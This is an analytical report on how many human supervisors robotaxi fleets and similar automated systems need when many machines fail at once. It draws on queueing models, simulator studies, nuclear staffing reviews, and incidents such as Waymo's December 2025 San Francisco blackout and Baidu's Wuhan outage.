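A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes a tenth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 10. In the worked example, a machine runs for about 200 minutes between one-minute requests, so the fan-out is 201 and 1,000 machines keep five supervisors fully busy. The figure of five is the offered load again, calculated from one machine's schedule instead of the whole fleet's requests.

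Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful, and that an operator who distrusts a robot intervenes sooner than necessary. Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. They therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly, for example by giving a person more robots than anyone could manage and counting how many are working at a typical moment. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the formula assumes ideal switching from one robot to the next, with no false alarms.

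The formula also works only if the robots need attention at different times. In the ten-robot example, the operator helps each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as its nine minutes run out. If all ten stop together, their neglect time (NT) is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of 1, which is the robot the operator is helping now. In a shared failure, the number of stopped machines each free supervisor can cover is the deadline divided by the handling time. With a ten-minute deadline and one-minute requests, that is ten machines rather than 201.

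### Waiting time in a drone simulator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for the time a machine spends waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IE + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. In an experiment to measure both delays, 12 people, most of them military cadets or officers, supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Each used one of four kinds of software support, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

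Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and waits for somebody to notice the problem averaged 264 seconds. Including both lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% for the system that acted by itself and by up to 67% for other software. A robotaxi that sends a request should avoid most of the second wait, but one whose software doesn't detect that it is stuck will still wait for somebody to notice.

One software aid made things worse. It highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested schedule changes to spread the work. In the busier session, operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that already needed help, and long queues built up. A company should probably test a new sorting tool for emergencies under a heavy load before giving it to supervisors. But only three people used each version, so the comparison between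 the four kinds of software is weak.

Even with the correction, fan-out is unsuitable for sizing a reserve. In the worked example, a year without a shared failure has a mean wait of 0.4 seconds, which lowers the fan-out from 201 to just under 200. A year with the 600-machine failure has a mean wait of 0.9 seconds and a fan-out of 198. Using the mean wait during the failure itself, 37 minutes, gives a fan-out of about 6, but that wait depends on eight supervisors being free, so a planner would have to know the staffing level already in order to calculate it.

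### The Coventry University experiment

Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) announced that one person can safely monitor up to five vehicles. The figure comes from an experiment with 24 experienced drivers who had little practice at monitoring. Each did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine simulated cars. In the set-up described in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a large screen showed the view from every car, with a coloured border for the car's own estimate of risk, a short message explaining any stop, and a timer. Participants decided only whether a stopped car needed a person and, if so, assigned it to an imaginary second operator. They did not drive or advise the cars.

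The researchers measured performance, perceived workload, decision quality and situation awareness (how well a person understands what is happening and what will happen next). Awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring worked best with five to seven. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. With three cars, some called for help that the car did not need.

Coventry University reports that performance "dropped considerably" in the nine-car trials, while the abstract of *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes nine cars as a temporary surge that people could manage without significant degradation. Both could be true, since a moderate drop might not be statistically significant in a sample of 24. "Surge" here means that nine cars were on the screen, not that there were nine calls for help.

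The researchers never stopped all nine cars at once, so the experiment did not test simultaneous failures. Each car made a stop that might need intervention about once every ten minutes, and these stops lasted 51 seconds on average. Across nine cars, that is 0.9 stops a minute and an average of about 0.8 in progress at any moment, though two or three may have overlapped by chance.

The figure of five also doesn't contradict Waymo's ratio of roughly 43 vehicles per agent, because Waymo's agents answer requests and do not watch the cars. Monitoring the 1,000 machines in the worked example at five per person would take 200 people. That team could also serve as a reserve, clearing 600 one-minute requests in about three minutes, but it would cost 20 times as much as the team of ten.

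A second result, on missing alerts, is more relevant to shared failures. Normally, a car's border turned amber after the car had stood still for ten seconds. In the last event of each trial, the researchers withheld this alert for one car. They expected participants to miss more stops, but participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. Across all events, participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average.

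In a blackout, many cars stand still for minutes, some only because they are waiting in traffic behind others. Supervisors who can see them may intervene needlessly and lengthen the queue. They may also rely heavily on the cars' messages. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants intervened 92% of the time when a car requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. This is efficient as long as the messages are right. If one fault makes them wrong across a whole fleet, a supervisor who follows them is a poor safeguard, although Bogg and Birrell report no trial with false messages.

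### Handling time in a surge

None of these experiments measured how long a request takes when hundreds arrive together, so planners have to estimate it from the separate effects. One is the time a supervisor needs to switch cars, which includes working out where the next car is, what is blocking it and what it has already tried. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They tracked cursor movements and clicks but could not tell where reorientation ended and problem-solving began. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, also link task switching to the number of vehicles per operator, and list stress, perceived urgency and responsibility for the decision as other influences on performance. Their framework identifies what to measure but gives no times.

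Supervisors also make mistakes under pressure. In a shared failure, every supervisor is busy 100% of the time until the queue clears, well above the 70% limit that Cummings and colleagues applied to dispatchers. After a wrong answer, the same machine may send a second request a minute later.

The table shows how such effects change one line of the worked example, in which 600 machines stop and supervisors must finish every request within ten minutes. Each row changes one assumption. The sizes of the changes are illustrative, except for the 70% limit.

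| Assumption | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|
| One minute per request | 62 |
| One answer in ten fails and the machine asks again | 69 |
| Reorientation adds 15 seconds per request | 77 |
| Nobody works more than 70% of the time | 89 |
| Handling time doubles to two minutes | 122 |

The last figure assumes that requests from the 400 unaffected machines still take a minute each. If those also take twice as long, the total is 124 supervisors. A company that planned for one minute per request and has 62 supervisors on duty would need 20 minutes instead of ten to handle all the requests.

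Doubling may be too pessimistic. In the drone experiment, the time people took to solve a problem did not differ significantly between sessions with seven and 13 changes of plan, but the waits in the queue and the unnoticed waits did. This is some evidence that a heavier load makes machines wait longer without making each job much longer, but the sample was small, and 13 events in half an hour is far fewer than 600 at once. A common cause may even shorten the work, since a supervisor who has dealt with 20 dead traffic signals knows what to look for at the next one.

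Handling time can also fall because supervisors under pressure approve proposed actions after a glance. If they spend 20 seconds on each request instead of a minute, the eight free supervisors in the worked example clear the queue in 25 minutes instead of 75.

Systems that act unless somebody objects make this worse. Suppose all 600 machines announce a plan at once and carry it out after 30 seconds, like the drones that fired by themselves. If a check takes ten seconds, eight supervisors can check 24 plans in time. The other 576 go ahead unchecked, and because they never wait in a queue, there is no backlog to show that supervision has stopped.

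### Keeping reserve staff alert

The 22 supervisors who could meet a 30-minute deadline are busy only 23% of the time on an ordinary day. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce awareness, as overload can. The Coventry participants with three cars instead interfered too much. Supervisors in a quiet control room could plausibly react either way, and the two problems need different remedies.

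The Coventry researchers recommend giving each supervisor a moderate number of vehicles. Their amber alert reduced unnecessary interventions, apparently because it reassured supervisors that the car had detected the delay, but it also reduced necessary interventions.

A company with a large reserve could keep its on-duty supervisors moderately busy by rotating who answers ordinary requests. If eight of the 22 supervisors answer them all, each of the eight is busy 63% of the time. By the Erlang formula, 17% of requests then wait, but the mean wait over all requests is only about three seconds. Rotation does not reduce reserve capacity as long as the other 14 can join the live queue at once, and it keeps all the supervisors in regular contact with real requests.

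Whether it preserves attention over months is unknown. The Coventry trials lasted 15 minutes and the drone sessions 30. If one shared failure happens each year, a reserve supervisor who works 40 of the week's 168 hours will be on duty for one about every four years. Many supervisors will face their first shared failure with only the experience they gained in training.

### Nuclear staffing after Fukushima

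The nuclear power industry has gone further than vehicle fleets in planning staff for an event that affects all units at once. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, causing emergencies at several reactors at the same time. A year later the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked American plants to assess whether they had enough staff for such an event. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guideline for Assessing Beyond Design Basis Accident Response Staffing and Communications Capabilities* (2012) explains how the industry would respond to this request.

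The assessments assumed an external event more severe than the plant must be designed to withstand, affecting every reactor on the site, with a long loss of mains power. Staff had to be able to keep the fuel cool and the containment intact at all the reactors at once, and to look after the spent fuel pools. Planners also assumed that blocked roads would stop anyone from reaching the site for the first few hours. For the rest of the first 24 hours, helpers might have to arrive on foot, by small boat or by helicopter.

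A robotaxi company with a one-hour deadline could apply the same assumption to technicians who have to cross a city with no traffic signals.

In the first phase, sites with several reactors assessed most emergency tasks, with results due by April 30, 2013. The second phase, which covered new measures for surviving a long power loss, came later because plants had not yet written the procedures. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that planners could count the staff accurately only once they knew the individual steps. It offered criteria instead of a standard staffing table because plants organise their emergency teams very differently.

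A separate NRC rule required plants to show that on-shift staff with emergency duties had no other job that would stop them from performing those duties in time. The same problem arises when a fleet supervisor is counted both as an adviser and as the person who answers the fire brigade.

An assessment of this kind is a paper calculation that depends on the estimated time for each step. Drills can test those estimates. In 2015 the NRC proposed adding to its general regulations a requirement for drills or exercises and a staffing analysis for events at several reactors. The summary of a draft final rule still listed drills, but the summary of the rule that took effect in September 2019 does not mention them (NRC, 2019). NRC staff had meanwhile concluded that plants were already dealing with periodic training and drills under an order issued after Fukushima.

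### One control room for 12 reactors

NuScale, an American company, designed a power station with up to 12 small reactors, called modules, run from one control room. Existing rules would have required as many as 12 licensed operators at the controls. NuScale proposed six, and later three. To support these numbers, it tested crews in a full simulator of the control room, using some of the hardest situations it could identify.

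The first test, in August 2016, used two crews of six. It took two weeks, and the NRC audited one of those weeks, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each crew went through three scenarios. In one, operators had to add water to a module's containment within about 90 minutes to prevent damage to the reactor core. Another disturbed several modules at once, and the third involved widespread failures of the automatic controls. Both crews passed, but a member of an NRC advisory committee said that many members were confused about which of the six operators did what. NuScale (2020) describes a broader test that followed, with 12 full scenarios and three crews.

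In 2019 NuScale repeated the staffing test with two crews of three and new scenarios, and it later published the results with the NRC's evaluation (NuScale, 2021). To put the crews under stress, NuScale designed the first scenario so that one module suffered core damage whatever the operators did. The second combined a severe event on one module with further problems on another. The third affected all 12 modules, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand, though without time pressure.

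The NRC judged the crews on three measures. The most important was whether they finished their tasks correctly and within the time limits. They did, except for one administrative task with no deadline, which a crew put aside for a more urgent problem. The second measure was workload, which operators rated from 0 to 100. Averages ranged from 10 to 28, but one supervisor's rating peaked at 80 in the scenario that nobody could win. The third was situation awareness, tested with questionnaires during the scenarios, and scores were between 90% and 100%.

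In May 2021 the NRC accepted three operators as the minimum, with conditions. The plant must not rely on operators in the accidents it is designed to withstand. Only two human actions may be important in more severe accidents, and one person must be able to do each from the control room. The NRC also assumed that somebody else calls outside agencies and that the crew doesn't also serve as the fire brigade. If a later design changes any of this, whoever runs the plant has to reassess the staffing.

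Three people can look after 12 modules largely because a module that shuts down stays safe for a long time without them. In the reserve formula, the deadline is long and the number of requests is at most 12. A robotaxi company could use the same method, but not the ratio of four modules per operator unless its vehicles were equally harmless when stopped.

The sample was also small, with two crews and three scenarios making six trials. If the trials were independent and a crew had a 39% chance of failing each one, six passes in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% with the same confidence would take 29 passes in a row. The NRC also considered the plant's design, the wide time margins and the earlier tests, which is reasonable when the physics leaves operators with little to do. A fleet whose safety depends on quick answers would need many more trials.

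### Tests that staff expect

Simulators and drills can show what paper analysis can't, such as how long a task takes at full load, which steps people forget and which screens confuse them. NuScale changed its displays and procedures after operators' comments in an earlier test. For a vehicle fleet, a simulated blackout could provide measured handling times to replace the guesses in the table above.

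Test results are less informative if participants know the scenarios in advance. NuScale wrote new scenarios in 2019 because it had already published the old ones. The participants had no access to the new scenarios and had not helped to develop them, and only three of the 20 events in the test had come up in their practice sessions. NuScale says it chose participants by availability and location, not by past performance. These precautions make it unlikely that the crews had rehearsed their responses, although their refresher course did include a list of the actions that had an assumed time limit in the plant's analysis.

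But the crews knew that they were in a test and that something would soon go wrong. They had just had 30 hours of simulator practice. All three operators were in the control room at the start, whereas the staffing plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. The NRC asked about this, and accepted NuScale's answer that two people could manage until the third returned. That answer is convincing for a plant with hours to spare, but the first few minutes matter much more in a fleet with a ten-minute deadline. If supervisors in the worked example need three minutes to return to their desks and realise that hundreds of machines have stopped, seven minutes remain, and the company needs 88 people instead of 62. An announced drill, with everybody seated and waiting, would not measure this delay.

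A surprise drill can show how supervisors respond without warning, but it is harder to run while the same staff look after real vehicles. A company can test some parts separately. It can call off-duty staff unannounced at three in the morning and record who answers and how soon each could start work, without requiring them to start. It can also insert a few simulated requests into an ordinary shift to see whether staff still check requests properly after hours with little to do. Neither test would reproduce the fear of a real emergency, and staff who know that some requests are fake may treat a real one as a test.

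## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

The supervisors in the experiments looked after 12 machines at most. Robotaxi companies have had to deal with far more at once. The best-documented case is the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, when Waymo's vehicles sent more requests than its remote assistants could promptly answer. The accounts that the company and the city filed with the CPUC largely agree on the sequence of events.

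### The San Francisco blackout

The cause was a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility. According to Fortune, 130,000 homes and businesses lost power, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Some traffic signals were dark from noon. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic. They had to move it so that more crews could get through.

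At about 3 p.m. some of Waymo's own facilities lost power, and the company began calling cars back to its depots while continuing to carry passengers. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a vehicle sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose well above the usual volume. Responses slowed, and some vehicles stood at intersections waiting for them.

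The city's SFMTA filing gives the times of two emergencies in the next hour. Dispatchers sent an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo vehicle stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to have the vehicle moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, firefighters were responding to a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived at 5:36, but a robotaxi blocked another. The city had twice sent the companies a notice to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

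At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, describes five such messages over three hours. Waymo paused its service at about 5:55 and, according to Mission Local (2025), announced the pause a little after 7. It told its vehicles to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves to avoid adding to the jams.

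The city received most of its reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m., after the pause. Seven of the day's 42 reports involved blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana told the mayor that all the locations had been clear since before 7. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

### Stops, vehicles and dark signals

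SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, and KQED gave a similar figure. Both seem to have mistaken stops for vehicles. Waymo reported 1,593 stops but only 829 vehicles that operated in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m., an average of 1.9 stops per vehicle. A spokesperson's figures, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, also imply that some vehicles stopped more than once. The number of different vehicles that stopped is still unknown.

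This count covers vehicles defined as unable to proceed without outside help, but Waymo cautions that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was necessary.

The sources nearly agree on how many vehicles needed manual retrieval. The county authority counts at least 63. Waymo's spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 and first responders retrieved two. Some of these vehicles had already parked out of the way.

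Waymo's count of more than 7,000 dark signals crossed that day is compatible with 1,593 stops, because a vehicle that waited ten minutes and then crossed could appear in both figures. If every stop had happened at a different crossing, about 23% of crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. The true share was probably lower, since ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. But the crossings between noon and 5 p.m. mostly went smoothly, so the evening share must have been higher than the share for the whole day.

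### How a cautious rule produced a surge

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment and that the rule worked in smaller outages. A simple model shows how it could fail in a large one. Suppose 600 vehicles are in a blacked-out area, each requests confirmation once per ten minutes of driving, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. If no vehicle had to wait for an assistant to become free, the fleet would send nearly 60 requests a minute. That is an offered load of about 29, meaning that about 29 assistants would be busy on average.

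A waiting vehicle sends no new requests, so the queue doesn't grow forever. It settles at the point where the vehicles still driving send requests as fast as the assistants answer them:

| Assistants free for the blackout | Vehicles stopped at any moment | Mean time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 | 30 seconds |
| 25 | 100 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 400 | 20 minutes |

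Ten assistants can answer almost immediately in an outage of 60 vehicles, which create an offered load of about 3. In the large outage, which is ten times the size, the same ten assistants leave two thirds of the vehicles stopped in the street.

The model's inputs are invented, but its results may also help explain why Waymo chose to change its software. If each vehicle requests help half as often, 20 assistants can keep up, and the number of stopped vehicles falls from 200 to about 15. Doubling the number of assistants to 40 instead would leave 29 vehicles stopped.

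When Waymo marks a region as blacked out, its vehicles there can now treat a dark signal as part of a wider power cut and cross "more decisively". This probably removes much of the uncertainty that triggered their requests to staff. It helps only with blackouts, and only if somebody marks the region promptly.

Stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. One resident told Fortune of five Waymo vehicles crowding a single intersection, and a quarter of the city's reports mentioned more than one vehicle. If five robotaxis are stopped in one lane and the first is waiting for confirmation, answering help requests from the four behind it achieves nothing until the first one moves. Assistants who take requests from all over the city in order of arrival could spend much of their time on vehicles that are still blocked.

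In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that sorting requests poorly could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He adds that clearing a jam may require freeing particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the company's systems treat each vehicle separately. Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had created a triage system for operational problems, but it is unclear whether the system ranks vehicles by how many others they block.

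Early explanations focused on lost connections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks and that experts suspected the vehicles had lost contact with the remote centres. Smith also raised this possibility, and suggested that the vehicles might instead have received advice but rejected it as unsafe. Waymo's later account makes a general loss of contact unlikely, because the surge of requests reached its assistants. Poor connections or rejected advice may still explain some of the longest stops.

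### Deadlines and backups during the blackout

The stoppages had two shared causes, the power cut and the confirmation rule. Every vehicle followed the rule because they all ran similar software. Human drivers also slowed down at the dark signals, but they did not have to wait for an answer from a remote centre.

California's 30-second limit for answering emergency calls was not yet in force, so how quickly the company had to respond depended on the emergency. The ambulance case suggests that answering calls faster would not have been enough. Staff asked Waymo to move the vehicle at 5:28, and 27 minutes later they were still asking when a field team would come. Waymo apparently needed a technician there, or a clear road for one, more than it needed someone to answer the phone.

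Several of the backups depended on each other or on the same power supply. Waymo's remote assistants serve all its cities from a common pool, so vehicles elsewhere may have waited longer too, although the company has not reported on this. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in vehicle requests had also delayed answers on the emergency hotline. The company therefore could not count the hotline as a separate channel. The depots were another weak point, since some of Waymo's facilities had no power. A widely shared video showed robotaxis with their blinkers on outside a depot in the Mission District.

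City crews ended up serving as the reserve. Firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the vehicle's microphone. If the company can't move the vehicle remotely, it may release control so that the firefighters can drive the vehicle away. These steps take time, and the same blackout also makes the crews busier. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58% to 801.

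Mayor Lurie's phone call to Waymo was the only backup that worked quickly. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that he got through "pretty immediately". But a mayor can relay only a few locations, and planners should not count on a mayor being available.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the remote assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference. This answer is convincing, since staff outside San Francisco still had electricity and were not stuck in its traffic. Distance would matter more if the job required local knowledge, such as which streets the police had closed.

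### The slow halt

Waymo paused its service almost an hour after the surge began and nearly three hours after it had started calling some cars back. Its staff told the hearing that the company waited because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations instead of cancelling trips at once, and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic.

Vehicles also remain on the streets after a service pauses. Those with passengers finish their trips, and empty ones have to cross more dark signals to reach a depot, which may produce more requests. Telling them to park first was sensible because a parked vehicle needs no confirmation. Recovery took much longer than the surge. Tow-truck operators told Axios they had been towing Waymo vehicles for hours before service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

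Smith connects the stops to the definition of a safe stop. Under the industry's usual scale, a "level 4" vehicle must be able to reach a safe state, called the minimal risk condition, without a person, while a "level 3" vehicle may rely on one to take over. He argues that a vehicle that pauses in a traffic lane when a human driver would not may belong in level 3. He wants the definition of the minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. A staffing planner could then assume that vehicles still waiting for a response were at least out of traffic.

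### Disagreement over responsibility

Waymo's lawyer told the CPUC in January that the blackout was a "novel and challenging event" and that the advice to residents to stay home showed how extraordinary it was. But Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time." Koopman told Fortune that the software had apparently not failed, and called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many requests at once.

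Blackouts are common in California, but one that darkens a third of San Francisco is much rarer, so both sides are partly right. Koopman's view is stronger for planning. Waymo knew that its vehicles sometimes asked for confirmation at dark signals, and it had data from smaller outages, so it could have estimated how many requests a citywide outage would produce, much as in the table above.

Koopman also said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles had trouble. This is harder to judge, partly because Waymo and the city give different times for when the trouble began. Waymo says about 5 p.m., but the city's dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., and Carroll said that problems had started almost immediately. A pause at 3 p.m. would probably have left few passengers on board when the surge came, but it would also have removed a means of transport while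 the regional trains and the city's light rail were running reduced services. In hindsight the earlier pause looks clearly better, but a manager who believed PG&E's estimates could reasonably have hesitated.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and said the vehicles could have avoided the jams if they had been free to cross without human confirmation. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, doubted that any company could employ enough remote operators for emergencies that come without warning (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). In the model above, 20 extra assistants would have solved the problem, and a large company can afford them. But Gruberg would probably be right about an earthquake that blocked roads and cut mobile networks.

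Cummings asked for federal regulation of remote operations, including a requirement for backup staff in a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A second remote centre would satisfy some versions of the backup requirement but help little in a surge like this one. A rule requiring tests of how quickly a company clears a given surge would address the problem more directly.

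City officials objected most strongly to the use of first responders. Carroll said they had become "default roadside assistance", and that this could delay help for people in life-threatening situations. Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relied on first responders too much. Participants at the hearing also discussed partnerships with companies such as DoorDash, whose couriers could attend to stalled robotaxis. Unlike technicians at a depot, couriers are already spread across the city, but they would need training and would face the same traffic.

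### What Waymo declined to disclose

At the CPUC conference in January, Waymo's lawyer told Judge Robert Mason that even the raw number of stopped vehicles was a trade secret. He argued that a competitor could combine that number with a map of the dark signals to work out how intensively Waymo uses its fleet. Waymo later decided to publish the number of stops, which suggests that it came to see the risk as tolerable.

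San Francisco's supervisors held their own hearing on March 2, 2026. SFCTA lists three things that Waymo's representatives declined to disclose: how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote operators to the total fleet, and when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. The ratio matters least, because Waymo had already published the number of remote operators and the fleet size in February. The durations matter much more, because without them the city cannot tell whether most of the 1,593 stops lasted three minutes or thirty.

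The representatives also would not commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software. During the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent a notice at 5:32, but a robotaxi blocked the road and a dispatcher had to phone. If vehicles acted on the notices automatically, fewer requests would reach staff.

### Gridlock on July 4, 2026

Dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck again after the Independence Day fireworks, this time in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park. Some lost power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that one resident sat in the traffic for two hours. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations.

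More remote assistants would probably have helped little. A car in gridlock may already have a route but no room to move, and remote assistants cannot recharge its battery. Until the battery runs out, the car needs only a gap in the traffic. After that, it needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same jam. The software change after the blackout does not address this cause of stoppages.

Unlike the blackout, the fireworks had a known time and place, so a company can prepare for such an evening by charging its vehicles, limiting rides near the park and placing tow trucks outside the likely jam. The reports do not establish which of these Waymo did. They also give no exact count of stuck vehicles or empty batteries, so the size of the event can't be compared with that of the blackout.

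### Cruise and the loss of contact

Cruise, which has since closed, had smaller group stoppages with a different cause. WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) used internal messages and documents to report that nearly 60 vehicles stopped over a 90-minute period on June 28, 2022, after losing contact with a company server. As many as 20 of them created a jam downtown. At another intersection, a person who seemed to work for Cruise parked across the road and tried to direct traffic away.

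Six weeks earlier, on May 18, the company had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Staff could not see where the vehicles were or talk to the passengers. They also could not use the backup system for steering stopped vehicles to the side of the road, because it failed at the same time. A Cruise spokesperson said that the vehicles had been able to move over by themselves. The internal documents describe them as stopped in the street, and WIRED could not reconcile the two accounts.

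In August 2023, nearly a dozen Cruise cars blocked a street in San Francisco's North Beach when they lost their connection for a few minutes, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*.

A lost connection raises the number of supervisors needed, because they can do nothing until it returns. In the worked example, finishing 600 requests within 30 minutes takes 22 supervisors. If the connection is down for the first 20 minutes, the company needs 62 to finish in the remaining ten minutes. If it is down for the full 30 minutes, no number of supervisors is enough. The vehicles then have to get out of the way by themselves, or technicians have to find them, which is difficult when the company cannot see their positions.

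### Baidu's vehicles in Wuhan

The largest stoppage of this kind hit Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, on March 31, 2026. At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 vehicles were affected. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, estimates 80 to 100, some on the city's ring roads, where other cars hit them from behind. Police reported no injuries.

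The same article attributes the stoppage to a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop in place. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). This explanation is plausible, but Baidu had still not published the cause or its corrections in September.

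Passengers' experiences differed widely. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a man who saw a message on his screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten, he pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed the network and let him get out. In 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger says the emergency button cut him off each time and he needed more than 20 calls to get through. A third spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. His car had stopped on an elevated road, and he stayed inside because of the passing traffic.

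The five-minute promise may have been a standard message for a single breakdown. Baidu would have needed a technician near almost every car to keep that promise for 100 cars across a city. Police and transport officials went out along with the company's staff, so public workers became part of the reserve in Wuhan too.

The consequences outlasted the stoppage. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day and reopened it in a few outer districts about four months later. Chinese regulators paused new permits for the whole industry, at least their second such pause after an incident involving Baidu, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Authorisations had resumed by late July. A company that weighs the cost of extra staff only against a few hours of lost fares would therefore underestimate what a mass stoppage can cost.

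### Missing request logs and staff rosters

None of these cases provides the numbers a planner most needs. In the model of the blackout, 20 assistants who take 30 seconds per answer leave 200 vehicles stopped for five minutes each, and so do 40 assistants who take a minute. The two situations look identical from the street, but the first calls for more staff and the second for simpler questions or better screens.

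A log of requests would distinguish between them and help test Smith's explanations. Repeated requests from one vehicle would suggest that it was rejecting advice, answers sent to vehicles stuck behind others would point to poor sorting, and gaps in the messages would suggest lost connections. The staff roster is just as important, because 5 p.m. on that Saturday in San Francisco was 9 a.m. on Sunday in the Philippines. Waymo has not said how many assistants were working then or how many more it called in.

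Public reports are also a biased sample. People film robotaxis that block an intersection, and journalists write about them. The smaller outages in which Waymo's assistants kept up went almost unreported, so the known cases cannot show how often a reserve was large enough. Much of the evidence about Cruise comes from leaked messages, and another company with the same problem but no leak would appear not to have it.

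## Shared failures in air traffic control and office computing

The public record of the robotaxi stoppages does not show when staff were called or when they arrived. Investigators have published those times for a British air traffic control failure on August 28, 2023, when people had to do by hand a job that a computer normally did more than ten times as fast. In July 2024, a faulty software update stopped millions of office computers, many of which needed a person at the keyboard to fix them.

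### One flight plan and two identical systems

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over Britain, receives a plan for each flight from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. A program extracts the British part of the route for the controllers' screens. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, explains how one flight plan stopped the program.

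The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, arrived at 08:32 on a public holiday. The program looked for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because the airline's original plan did not list them, and then tried Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did list DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The program then shut down, as designed, to avoid sending controllers data that might be corrupt.

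The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This setup protects well against a broken computer, which NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, say was the main purpose of the backup, but not against an input that both systems process in the same way. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the plan away from the second system.

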